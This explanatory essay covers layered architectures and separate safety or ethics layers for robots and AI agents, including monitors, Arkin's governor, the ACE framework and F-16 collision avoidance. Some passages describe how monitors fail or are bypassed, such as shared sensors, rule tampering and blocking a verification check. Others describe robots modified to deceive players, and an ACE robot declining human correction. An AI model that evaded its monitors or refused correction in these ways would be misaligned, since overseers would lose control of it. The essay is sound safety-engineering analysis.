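# Layered architectures for autonomous AI, and the assurance a separate safety layer provides

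## Layers, governing layers and what assurance means

A layered architecture divides control of an autonomous machine among a stack of controllers, each working at its own speed on its own kind of problem. The lowest layer moves motors or control surfaces. Higher layers choose routes and break tasks into steps. In some designs, further layers check the machine's reasoning or hold a statement of its purpose. Builders of robots, automated cars, aircraft and software agents all use versions of this design.

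Capability layers do the task, by perceiving, planning or moving. Many designs add a governing layer, which has the authority to block, alter or replace the capability layers' commands. A governing layer is attractive because it can stay small. An engineer can check a short program that brakes when an obstacle comes too close, but nobody can check exhaustively how a neural network will drive a car. Designers hope to gain confidence in the whole machine from the part that people can understand. How far that works depends on how separate the governing layer is from the capability layers, and engineers use "separate" to mean several different things.

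### One robot, four layers

A robot that carries medicines through a hospital might have four layers. The lowest, a motor controller, compares each wheel's speed with the commanded speed every few milliseconds and corrects any difference. The planner works over seconds, picking a corridor and switching to another if a trolley blocks the way. A third layer checks the planner's reasoning. If the planner has sent the robot to the same broken lift three times, this layer makes the planner change its approach or calls a porter. The top layer holds the robot's purpose, which is to bring the right medicine to the right ward without hurting anyone.

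A layer governs if it can stop what other layers are doing, whatever its position in the stack. The purpose layer governs if it can cancel a plan, but if it only hands goals down to the planner, it is one more capability layer. A switch behind the front bumper that cuts the motor current on contact also governs, though it sits at the bottom of the stack and does no reasoning.

The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a simpler delivery robot. Its top layer keeps a list of named places, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them down with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards those coordinates and turns left whenever the robot's single whisker, which points 30 degrees to the right, touches something. The lowest layer sets the wheels and reports the position. The robot has no map and no layer models the whole problem, yet in simulation it gets round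 obstacles not listed in its program and visits its destinations in order. The textbook favours this arrangement mostly because a single chain from perception through reasoning to action is too slow, since deliberation about distant goals delays the quick reactions that keep a robot from hitting walls. Lower layers therefore run faster, plan less far ahead and pass a simplified picture upwards.

### How robot builders came to layers

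Until about 1985, the standard robot design was a single chain called sense-plan-act. Sensors fed a model of the world, a planner used the model to compute a plan, and an executor carried it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how this design failed. The world changed while the planner was still computing. When a step had an unexpected outcome, the executor continued with a plan that no longer fit the situation, and researchers ended up chasing their robots to press the emergency stop.

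James Albus and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) kept the planning but spread it over many levels. Their hierarchy sends goals down and requests for correction up. *Behavior Generation in Intelligent Systems* (Albus and Meystel, 1997) traces it back to a reference model for robots on the space station. *4-D/RCS* (Albus, 1997) sets out the version for military ground vehicles, which copies an army's chain of command and covers everything from moving one actuator over milliseconds to operations over months. In one layout for a single vehicle, the lowest level plans 0.05 seconds ahead, and each higher level plans ten or twelve times further ahead than the one below it, up to 24 hours.

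Albus also wrote that the architecture "assures" that the vehicles will always obey direct orders from human commanders. This is a fair description of the intended flow of commands, but a weak use of "assures". A chart of who commands whom cannot show that the software will follow it when a sensor fails or a message goes missing, and the document was version 0.1 of a reference model.

Rodney Brooks at MIT divided robot control into layers by behaviour, in a design he named the subsumption architecture (*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, 1986). Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 explores, and level 3 builds maps and plans routes, with more ambitious levels above. Engineers build level 0 first, debug it thoroughly and then leave it unchanged. A higher layer takes control by feeding its own data into the lower layer's internal connections and suppressing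 the data that normally flows there. The lower layer keeps running, so if the higher one produces nothing in time, the robot still behaves sensibly at a lower level of competence.

That fallback makes the design more robust. But the newer, more complicated layers can override the old, well-tested one that avoids collisions. Gat quotes Hartley's 1991 objection that the low level should sometimes override the higher ones. A governing layer roughly turns that correction into a principle by giving the simple part final authority.

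Subsumption also reached its limits. Its most ambitious robot, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly. Around 1990, at least three groups developed a three-layer design more or less independently: a fast controller that ties sensors to motors, a slow deliberator that plans, and a sequencer between them that picks which behaviour the controller should run. Gat thinks there is a reason for the number three. The controller holds almost no memory, the sequencer stores information about the past, and the deliberator makes predictions about the future, so each kind of stored information can go stale only in the layer equipped to handle it. He also wanted controllers to detect their own failures so that the other layers could step in, because nobody can design a failure-proof controller for a real robot. This works only if the failed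 controller still functions well enough to report the failure, which is one reason to want an outside check.

### Layering for speed: the Tri-Spirit design

Speed and manageable complexity were the reasons for nearly all of this work, and they still are. *Rethinking AI Hardware* (Chen, 2026) proposes the Tri-Spirit architecture for AI agents that run partly on phones, wearables and other small devices. A "Super Layer", usually a large language model in the cloud, sets long-range goals over seconds to minutes. An "Agent Layer", a smaller language model on the device, breaks tasks into steps in milliseconds to seconds. A "Reflex Layer" uses fixed tables and simple state machines, with no language model, to act in microseconds to milliseconds. When the Agent Layer has handled the same kind of task often enough, a compiler turns its steps into a "habit" that the Reflex Layer can run alone.

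Chen tested the design only in simulation, on 2,000 synthetic tasks. Compared with sending every task to the cloud, the three layers cut the mean delay from 2,146 to 523 milliseconds (75.6%) and energy use by 71.1%. They made 30% fewer calls to language models, and 77.6% of the tasks could finish without a network. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly different percentages from its abstract and results.) Each layer's delay was an input to the simulation, drawn from a normal distribution calibrated to published benchmarks, so the result mostly reflects how many tasks avoid the cloud. In Chen's own breakdown, assigning tasks to layers at random, in the same proportions, gave the same 523 milliseconds. A variant that never used the cloud averaged 93 milliseconds, 95.7% less than the baseline, and Chen concedes that any system that runs its tasks locally would get most of the advantage.

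Chen did not measure safety. The design includes three gates that a plan must pass before the Reflex Layer executes it: the model that wrote the plan must report enough confidence in it, a small risk classifier must classify the action as acceptable under a table of rules, and a deterministic check must succeed. Chen never tested these gates with an unsafe plan, yet the claim that habits inherit the safety of the plans they came from depends on them. Another problem is that the confidence score comes from the model being checked, and a plan that fails a gate may go for review to the Super Layer, which may have produced it.

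### What "separate" can mean

Tri-Spirit, like Albus's and Brooks's designs, divides functions, meaning that different components do different jobs. Isolation is stricter and means that one component cannot corrupt another's memory, timing or messages. Independence means that one component's failure does not make another's more likely. The hospital robot example shows why division does not guarantee isolation and why isolation does not guarantee independence.

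A safety monitor is a component that watches the system as it runs and decides when to intervene. For example, the robot could have a monitor that reads the distance to the nearest object from a sonar and cuts the motors at half a metre. Suppose a second programmer writes the monitor as a separate module, but it runs in the same program as the planner, on the same processor. The functions are divided, but a bug in the planner can still overwrite the half-metre setting with zero, or get stuck in a loop and use up the processor time that the monitor needs. In the subsumption architecture, this sort of interference is deliberate, because higher layers work by reaching into the connections of lower ones.

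So the builders move the monitor to its own processor, with its own memory and its own wire to the motor relay. The monitor is now isolated, and nothing the planner does can interfere with it. But both still take their distances from the same sonar. Gat describes how robots of this kind hit things because a smooth surface reflects the sound away, so no echo comes back and the reading shows open space. The planner steers at the wall because the wall is missing from its data, and the monitor doesn't stop it because the wall is missing from its data too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault or circumstance defeats several components at once.

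The bumper switch would catch this case, but only after a collision. Other shared causes would remain. A wet floor may stretch the braking distance beyond what both programmers assumed, or both may have worked from a specification with the same mistake. An engineer can build isolation with separate hardware and then inspect it. Independence is harder to establish because the argument has to cover every circumstance the two components share.

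### Assurance, and a billion hours

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system behaves as intended. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish it from verification, validation and certification. Verification determines whether the system meets its requirements, and validation whether it meets the needs of the people who use it. If the specification requires the hospital robot to stop within half a metre, a braking test verifies that it does. Validation determines whether half a metre is enough in a corridor where children run, so a robot can pass verification and fail validation. Certification determines whether a system conforms to a set of criteria or standards for its class. It may draw on verification and validation, but how far a certificate can be trusted depends on the quality of those criteria.

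How much confidence is enough depends on the possible harm. The best-known standard comes from commercial aviation, where a catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by trying the system out, because a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 114 years to log a billion hours, and even at the permitted rate, one catastrophic failure would be expected in that time.

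Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot provide very high confidence, and that engineers must also thoroughly understand how the critical components work internally. This is expensive but possible for conventional software, though they report that people consider it infeasible for components that use machine learning.

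Safety standards assign a component an integrity level, which is the rigour they demand of it, based on how serious its failure could be. A component whose failure could kill someone gets a high level and requires strict design, analysis and testing, while one whose failure would only annoy the customer needs ordinary quality management. One of the basic standards is IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses it to judge whether the makers of a safety-critical system have reduced risk as far as English law requires.

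A learned planner fits badly into this scheme. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, find problems at each of the usual development steps. Engineers struggle to write a complete specification for a learned component, to trace a wrong output to its cause, or to know what else has changed after retraining. The component can be wrong even when its developers have followed a reliable process exactly.

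### The bargain

Morikawa and Matsubara describe how a clause of IEC 61508-2 lets engineers use a learned component that nobody can verify. The engineers add a safety monitor outside the component and establish sufficient independence between the two. This means analysing both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one component's fault makes the other fail, and removing the underlying causes. The learned component may then count as not safety-related, and the monitor, which can be verified, takes over the integrity level that the component would otherwise have needed.

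The complex part must still meet conditions before engineers may leave it outside the safety-related part. The automation company Omron reproduces the Commission's guidance on these in *Do control systems that place demands on a safety related system*. Engineers must assume that the control system fails dangerously more often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years of continuous running, and show that its actual rate is no higher than the one they assumed. They must also identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep it separate and independent from every safety-related system. For a learned planner, identifying the failure modes is likely to be the hardest of these, given what Morikawa and Matsubara found about specifying and tracing its behaviour.

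How much a monitor reduces risk depends on how independent its failures are from the planner's. Suppose the planner fails dangerously λ times an hour and the monitor stops a share c of those failures in time, known as its coverage. The rate of failures that get past the monitor is then λ × (1 − c). If λ is 10⁻⁵, reaching aviation's 10⁻⁹ requires a monitor that misses no more than one dangerous failure in 10,000. Suppose the monitor achieves this on the test bench, against obstacles the engineers chose, but one in a hundred of the planner's real failures happens in front of a surface that returns no echo to either component. The monitor misses at least that hundredth, so the rate cannot fall below 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too high. The bench test would not have revealed this, so coverage has to be measured on the failures the planner actually produces.

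Specialists differ in emphasis on how far to rely on a separate safety layer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that assurance should start from the system around the learned component, and they object to a drift from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI". Hobbs and colleagues favour run-time assurance, which uses a safety monitor and a simpler backup controller to keep a system safe in operation, instead of verifying the complex controller in advance. But they add that the method does not replace having some confidence in the complex controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses what the monitor may be made of. The monitor's guards need more assurance than the learned component they watch, and machine learning could make their behaviour unverifiable too, so it is reasonable to keep machine learning out of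 them. The drawback is that simple guards can apply only simple tests, which may miss some dangers in a hospital corridor.

### Four questions for a governing layer

The hospital robot's monitor could act only on the sonar's readings. A governing layer that takes its data from the capability layers, or from the same instruments they use, can share their errors even if its own code works well.

Governing layers differ in what they can do. The robot's monitor can only cut the motors, while others can alter a command or take over the controls entirely. A governing layer with more authority can prevent more accidents, but it can also do more damage when its own reading is wrong. Intervening too readily is also a problem, because tight constraints can make the learned part less effective, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns.

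Some machines have a safe state, a condition in which they can remain without causing harm. For the hospital robot, standing still usually qualifies, though perhaps not in the doorway of an operating theatre. The robot in *Hierarchical Control* travels at constant speed and cannot stop, so the best a monitor could do is command it to circle endlessly, which is safe only while nobody walks into its path. An aeroplane in flight is in much the same position.

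The evidence that a safety layer works may be a mathematical proof about a model of the machine, a test on real hardware, a record of years in service or a simulation. A proof holds only as far as the model matches the machine, and a simulation supports claims only about what it measured. For the three gates in Tri-Spirit, the evidence so far is a description of how they should behave.

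## The ACE framework and robots with a separate ethics layer

A short program can check a limit such as half a metre, but somebody or something has to interpret a value such as "reduce suffering" before a robot can act on it. Several designers have nevertheless tried to put a machine's values in a separate layer, with authority over the layers that carry out its tasks. One of the most ambitious attempts is the Autonomous Cognitive Entity (ACE) framework. *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities* (Shapiro, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a blueprint for software agents, game characters and robots, in which large language models do much of the reasoning.

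### Six layers and one command

Shapiro and colleagues took the idea of stacked layers from the OSI model, a standard description of how computer networks divide up their work. The order of the layers comes more from psychology. Like Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development and Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, ACE puts abstract principles at the top. Only ACE's bottom layer acts on the outside world.

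Their physical example is Jeeves, an imaginary robot that helps a family at home. A command to tidy up would travel down through the layers like this:

| Layer | What it works from | What it passes down |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirational | A written constitution and reports from the other layers | A mission to serve the family within the robot's ethical principles |
| Global Strategy | The mission, the layout of the home and the family's reactions | A decision to tidy, because clutter is building up and the family dislikes it |
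| Agent Model | The robot's reach, strength, battery and past failures | The same goal, cut down to what the robot can do |
| Executive Function | Everything above, plus resources and risks | A plan with priority areas, cleaning methods and tests for success |
| Cognitive Control | The plan, plus live data on mess, people and battery | One task, such as vacuuming the living room |
| Task Prosecution | The task, with definitions of success and failure | Movements of the robot's motors |

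Task Prosecution compares what happened with what Executive Function expected, and reports success or failure back up to Cognitive Control, which may repeat the task or switch to another. Cognitive Control also tracks the ratio of successes to failures, a function Shapiro and colleagues call "frustration". A low ratio signals that it should try a different approach. The hospital robot that kept returning to a broken lift needed a function like this.

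### A constitution in plain English

The Aspirational Layer's values are written as a text in three parts. The first part contains three "heuristic imperatives": reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding, each "in the universe". The second is a secondary framework, such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The third is a mission statement for the particular machine. Jeeves's mission is to serve the owner's family obediently.

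Shapiro and colleagues argue for plain text because people can read it and any number of models can share it. Training values into a model's internal settings carries the risk that the model will learn a different goal from the one its trainers intended, which researchers call an inner alignment problem.

The drawback is that a language model has to interpret the text each time, and the wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Shapiro and colleagues chose "reduce" over "minimize" so that the model would balance one aim against another, and they rank the three imperatives above human rights. A robot trying to reduce suffering in the universe might find many ways to do so that its owners would hate, and the main protection against them is the model's interpretation of the words.

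*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes the opposite approach. It defines the set of permitted actions mathematically and maps each proposed action into that set before the agent acts. This suits limits on speed or spending. But nobody has a formula for values such as reducing suffering, so a designer who wants a machine to respect them has to find a measurable proxy or go back to interpretation.

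### What the top layer can see and do

ACE's main safety claim rests on privilege separation, a principle from computer security under which each component gets only the permissions it needs. In ACE, each layer controls the one beneath it, and the Aspirational Layer has permission to change any of them. Shapiro and colleagues say that in the human brain, a fight-or-flight response can override a person's principles. They write that ACE departs from this ordering, "ensuring an agent always abides by its highest principles".

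"Ensuring" is as weak here as "assures" was in Albus's description of his military vehicles, and the text is inconsistent about which layers command which. In one passage, the Aspirational Layer can control lower layers directly, but in another, its output goes only to Global Strategy, which works it into its own plans. In the second case, a veto must pass through four layers before it reaches the one that drives the motors, and any of them could delay or garble it.

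The information that reaches the Aspirational Layer is a bigger worry, because the layer has no sensors and receives input only from the other layers, by way of Global Strategy. Suppose Jeeves is clearing a bedside table and its vision software classifies a paper cup holding someone's evening tablets as litter. Task Prosecution throws the cup away, detects that the table is clear, which was the definition of success, and accurately reports success. No software has crashed, but the Aspirational Layer has no basis for objecting because it receives only the report that the tidying succeeded.

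Shapiro and colleagues want only significant information to travel upwards. If Cognitive Control encounters a moral dilemma while choosing a task, it should pass the dilemma to the Aspirational Layer, much as a person might leave dinner to rescue a kitten from a predator. This requires the lower layer to detect the dilemma, but a governing layer is most needed when the layer below has failed to detect one.

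Global Strategy offers some protection because it builds its own picture of the home and might detect that the tablets are gone. However, it probably uses the same cameras, and it is the only channel to the top layer, so its own errors would reach the top unchecked. The paper's conclusion gives the Aspirational Layer read access to all layers, which would help if a message were lost or distorted between layers. It would not help with the tablets, because that error began at the camera. Some safety systems for aircraft and cars give the governing layer its own sensors, but ACE does not.

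Shapiro and colleagues also say that privilege separation aids corrigibility, or openness to correction. By this they mean correction by the Aspirational Layer, which monitors the other layers for departures from the constitution. People have less power to correct the robot. A family member's objection reaches the Aspirational Layer only through reports from the layers below, and Jeeves would politely decline any instruction that conflicted with its imperatives. That is welcome when the instruction is cruel, but if the constitution is badly worded or the model has misread it, the robot will also decline the instruction that would have corrected the error.

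### One model in several layers

ACE is "model agnostic", so a builder may choose any model for any layer. The cheapest choice would be to use a single language model for several layers, with different instructions for each. This would divide the functions, and with some care might also isolate the layers, but they would not be independent. If the model has wrongly learned that a certain cleaner is safe to mix with bleach, Executive Function will put the mixture in its plan and the Aspirational Layer will probably approve it.

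Shapiro and colleagues address this by recommending that "in the long run" an "ensemble of experts", meaning several models together, should make the Aspirational Layer's judgments, as a safeguard against bias and inner alignment problems. How much an ensemble helps depends on how differently its members fail. Suppose three models vote on each plan and each misses a tenth of the harmful plans. If their errors are unrelated, the majority misses only about 2.8%. But if the models were trained on much the same text, they might all miss the same 5% of harmful plans. If each still misses a tenth overall and their other errors are unrelated, the majority misses about 5.8%. Adding more models that miss the same 5% could never bring the figure below 5%.

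An ensemble also does nothing for the tablets in the paper cup, since every member would read the same report.

There are no measurements of ACE itself to compare with any of this. Shapiro and colleagues present two use cases, Jeeves and Bob. Bob is a character in the video game *The Sims 4* whose mission is to have a large, loving family. Both use cases are hypothetical accounts of what each layer would do. For example, Bob's Agent Model stores a record of his kitchen fires and steers him away from complex recipes. Shapiro and colleagues say that nobody had implemented the full model, and they propose a long programme of tests, including simulated attacks, formal verification and user studies. They did not measure how often the Aspirational Layer would catch a harmful plan, how often it would block a harmless one, or how long its deliberation would take. ACE is best treated as a hypothesis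 about design, which is roughly how they describe it.

More recent work spreads the checking over several layers. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a caregiver who tells a robot to visit three residents before 15:00, bring water if they need it and leave them alone during rest periods. A language model writes the plan. One layer checks the plan against intent, policy and ethics before the robot sets off. A second compares it with the current state of the building, before and during the trip, and a third enforces physical safety throughout. The robot therefore still has a chance to respond if a resident lies down for a nap after the ethics check. Each layer has a contract that states what it assumes about its input and what it guarantees about its output, and each layer's guarantee is meant to satisfy the next layer's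 assumption. ACE leaves vague what each layer relies on. The contracts make this explicit, but someone still has to show that the assumptions hold in a real building.

### Arkin's governor for armed robots

Roboticists built and tested narrower ethics layers long before ACE. In 2009, in work funded by the US Army, Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its actuators and deals only with commands to use lethal force. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe bounds.

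When the controller proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It checks these against a set of prohibitions, many of them from the laws of war, and a set of obligations from the mission's rules of engagement. The attack may go ahead only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. The governor then searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would neutralise the target with the least harm to bystanders. If even the best combination does more damage than the target's military importance allows, the governor blocks the attack and informs the rest of the system.

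Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose controller tried to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would have damaged the hospital and chose one that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical.

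Unlike all but a few governing layers, the governor nearly always has an option that is safe for bystanders. It can hold fire, so it can refuse to attack whenever the evidence is thin. Its weak point is the evidence itself, and the team named accurate identification of targets as a major assumption of the research. If the perception software labels a wedding party as a group of soldiers, and no protected building stands nearby, every statement the governor checks will support the attack. The design provides for extra intelligence from outside the robot, which might correct the label, but the team had not yet decided how to combine it with the robot's own perception.

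Just Security's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, a synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, describes two components besides the governor, which reviews an action once the robot has selected it. "Ethical behavioral control" restricts which actions the robot can select, and the "ethical adaptor" reviews actions afterwards and updates the constraints. Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to work beyond the battlefield and that his group had developed a version for health care. He could not say whether the military would adopt the architecture. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that researchers hand in such a project and get little or no feedback.

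### A robot that simulates consequences

Arkin's evidence came from simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts that had put even limited moral principles into physical robots, one of them Winfield's own. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the outcome of each action the robot might take next.

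In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. The engine rates the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the person scores 10. If it drives straight on, both fall in and score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the person at low speed, and both score 4. A simple rule picks the action. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. So it turns right, although standing still or turning left would be safer for the robot.

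The consequence engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can drive normally without it. Winfield wrote on Robohub that the engine rules out actions and leaves the rest to the controller. This slightly understates its power, because a layer that rules out every action except one effectively chooses what the robot does.

In the trials, a second robot stood in for the person and drove towards a virtual hole, 60 centimetres square, that it could not detect. The engine started a new cycle every half second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle could simulate 300 seconds, enough to follow 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. When the engine predicted a fall, the ethical robot drove at the second robot, whose ordinary collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole.

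With one robot in danger, the rescue succeeded every time, although Winfield and colleagues do not state the number of runs. They then put two robots in danger at once and ran the experiment 33 times. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, gives the breakdown:

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

In the 14 failures, the ethical robot had time to save one robot, but it started towards one, switched to the other and reached neither. The engine kept no memory from one cycle to the next, so a small change in the two positions could reverse its choice. Many of the successes were due to noise, because slight differences in starting time or position sometimes made one robot's danger show up first. With only 33 runs, the true rate of total failure could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 59%.

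This could happen even with every capability layer working correctly. A rule that held the robot to its first choice for a few seconds would probably have saved one robot in most runs. Gat gave this sort of job to the sequencer in a three-layer design. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing which robot to save because they thought ethicists should decide that. But whether to stick with a choice is a separate question, which an engineer could have answered.

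The robot also had unusually good information. An overhead tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the experimenters told the robot where the hole was. The simulator ran on a nearby laptop, and its model of the surroundings was fixed in advance, so the robot could not have coped with a new obstacle. The trials therefore tested how the robot chose actions under nearly ideal sensing. They did not test how the same layer would perform with a sonar that misses smooth walls.

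A layer this compact can be checked formally. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield built an executable model of the consequence engine and ran it through a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach and checks them for violations of a stated property. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) reports that the model selects actions to keep people out of harm's way whenever it can. This is much stronger evidence about the logic than a few dozen trials could give. However, the check covers a model of the engine and takes the ethical priorities as given. The language for stating those priorities was also very simple, and the three researchers judged it inadequate for a home robot that has to weigh a person's privacy against a duty to report.

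### Changing one line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) then examined what happens if someone alters the priorities. They used two humanoid Nao robots in a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human player and walked towards one of two spots on the floor that served as buttons. The other robot had information about which button was correct. It could do nothing, walk to either button or point at either button, and its "Ethical Layer" predicted the result of each option about once a second.

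The layer scores each predicted outcome with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is how far from the wrong button, in metres, the player or the robot will end up. A player who ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away from it scores almost 1. The layer takes over only if the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2. If the player is heading for the wrong button, doing nothing is worth 0.08 and pointing at the correct one is worth nearly 1, so the robot waves its arms and points.

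One line of code determines whose score counts:

- The ethical robot uses the player's score.
- The competitive robot uses its own score.
- The aggressive robot uses the player's score with a minus sign in front.

The competitive robot walked to the correct button whatever the player did, and blocked the way if the player was going there too. The aggressive robot waited until the player was heading for the correct button and then pointed at the wrong one. When the player was already making a mistake, it did nothing. The published traces show 18 runs, three for each robot and each initial choice, and the behaviour matched the changed line in every run.

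Vanderelst and Winfield admit that this is hardly surprising, and as engineering it isn't. They argue that helping people and harming them require the same knowledge. To steer a player away from a mistake, the robot has to predict where she is going, and its model of her has to include what she wants and that she will follow its advice. All of this stays in place and accurate after someone adds the minus sign.

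### A layer that people can read and replace

The single line also counts in favour of a separate layer, because a reviewer could find it and spot the minus sign, and the aggressive version would fail the first test anyone ran. If the same preferences were scattered through a neural network, a reviewer would have no such line to inspect, though an intruder would also have no single line to edit.

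The harm a swap can do depends on what else the layer contains. If the rule in the hospital robot's monitor is reversed, the motors will run near a wall and stop in an empty corridor. That is dangerous, but the monitor cannot lead anyone into harm because it has no model of what people want. The Nao robot's layer could lead people into harm because it included the predictions as well as the values.

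Arkin's governor falls somewhere between them. Each constraint has a flag that turns it on or off, partly so that operators can override it. Two key-holders must approve changes to the constraints that encode the laws of war.

ACE goes furthest, because Shapiro and colleagues present the ability to replace its principles as a feature. For fictional characters, they suggest substituting ancient Greek virtues or the Prime Directive from *Star Trek* while keeping the rest of the method. Changing one word would turn "reduce suffering" into "increase suffering". A language model trained to refuse harmful requests might refuse to act on the new text, but that protection would come from values inside the model, and ACE's designers did not want to have to put values there.

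Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three ways a robot's ethics could go wrong. A manufacturer could build in subtly exploitative behaviour, as Volkswagen did when it cheated on diesel emissions. An owner or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or deliberately, which is a reason to have no adjustable settings. Worst, in their view, a hacker could change the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They accept that hackers can also attack cars without explicit ethics, but they argue that those cars are harder to turn into weapons, because an ethical robot's behaviour depends on a small number of rules. The experiment does not test this claim. The experimenters had the source code and were entitled to change it, so they showed how little an intruder would need to alter after getting in, but not how hard it is to get in.

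Encryption would help, and so would having the robot check its rules with a secure server, though both fail if someone steals the keys. It is hard to say what should happen when the check fails. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had the failure disable the robot. In the 2018 version, it disables only the ethics layer, and the robot keeps running. Shutting down is reasonable for a laboratory robot but could be deadly for a car on a motorway. Continuing to run avoids that danger but lets an attacker remove the ethics layer just by blocking the connection, without breaking any encryption.

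They also became more sceptical between the two versions. In the preprint they still advocated ethical robots, provided that law and regulation kept up. Two years later they doubted that anyone should embed ethical decisions in safety-critical robots such as driverless cars, even with strong governance. That seems too sweeping if applied to all governing layers, since the objection is much weaker against a simple cut-out than against a layer that models people's wishes. Their objection does show that isolation is not enough, because a technician with the right password, or a thief who has stolen it, can replace even an isolated layer. Evidence about the layer must therefore include evidence that the code now running is the code that was tested. Even many successful trials of the ethical Nao robot would be worthless as evidence about the aggressive one, although the two programs differ by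 a single line.

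## Automatic ground collision avoidance in the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and Hobbs and colleagues describe how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The unconscious pilot could not respond to the recorded cockpit warnings, "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", or to his instructor, who was watching from his own aircraft and radioed him three times to recover, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance the aircraft would have fallen in about three seconds at the dive's average rate.

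Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* gives the date as 5 May and reports that the pilot, from an allied country, later met the engineers and test pilots who worked on the system. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and added to the pull himself. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and by about 2019 more than 600 US Air Force F-16s carried it.

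Auto GCAS is a governing layer over the pilot, who is the primary controller. Its task is easier to define than that of Arkin's or Winfield's ethics layers, because a computer can check directly whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground. Unlike any ethics layer, it also has a record in service.

### Predicting the recovery

An alarm that projected the aircraft's present path, and reacted whenever that path met the ground, would go off far too often, because fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose. Auto GCAS predicts a different path, the one the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It repeats the same steps throughout the flight:

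1. It estimates the aircraft's position and motion from the navigation instruments.
2. It simulates a recovery from there, using a model of the aircraft's performance.
3. It compares the simulated path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
4. If the path clears the terrain and the buffer, it leaves the pilot in control. If not, it flies the recovery.
5. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

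The F-16's system always recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Engineers can verify this one fixed manoeuvre in advance, a modest computer can simulate it quickly, and pilots know it from their training, although a manoeuvre tailored to the terrain might save some height. Hobbs and colleagues credit this familiarity with much of the system's good reputation among pilots. Versions for small drones, cargo aircraft and less agile aeroplanes may choose among three or more manoeuvres, presumably because an aircraft that cannot climb steeply sometimes has to turn away instead.

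### Why it waits until the last moment

The developers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not interfere, and their third that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a pull away from ground that posed no threat, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

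False alarms are less tolerable in a fighter than in other machines. A fighter that suddenly pulls up may ruin an attack or, during aerial refuelling, endanger the tanker as well. A lift door's sensor can be very sensitive because a needless reopening delays passengers by only a few seconds.

In a 1995 study of how late the system could act, pilots flew at the ground with different dive angles, bank angles, speeds and loads. Each pilot pulled up at the limit of his or her comfort, then rated the timing, the harshness of the recovery and the anxiety it caused. The researchers measured each recovery by its "time available", which is zero if the aircraft would barely scrape the ground and grows as the pilot acts earlier. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system isn't considered a nuisance if it intervenes with less time available.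 An aircraft diving as fast as the student's would lose about 1,400 feet in 1.5 seconds.

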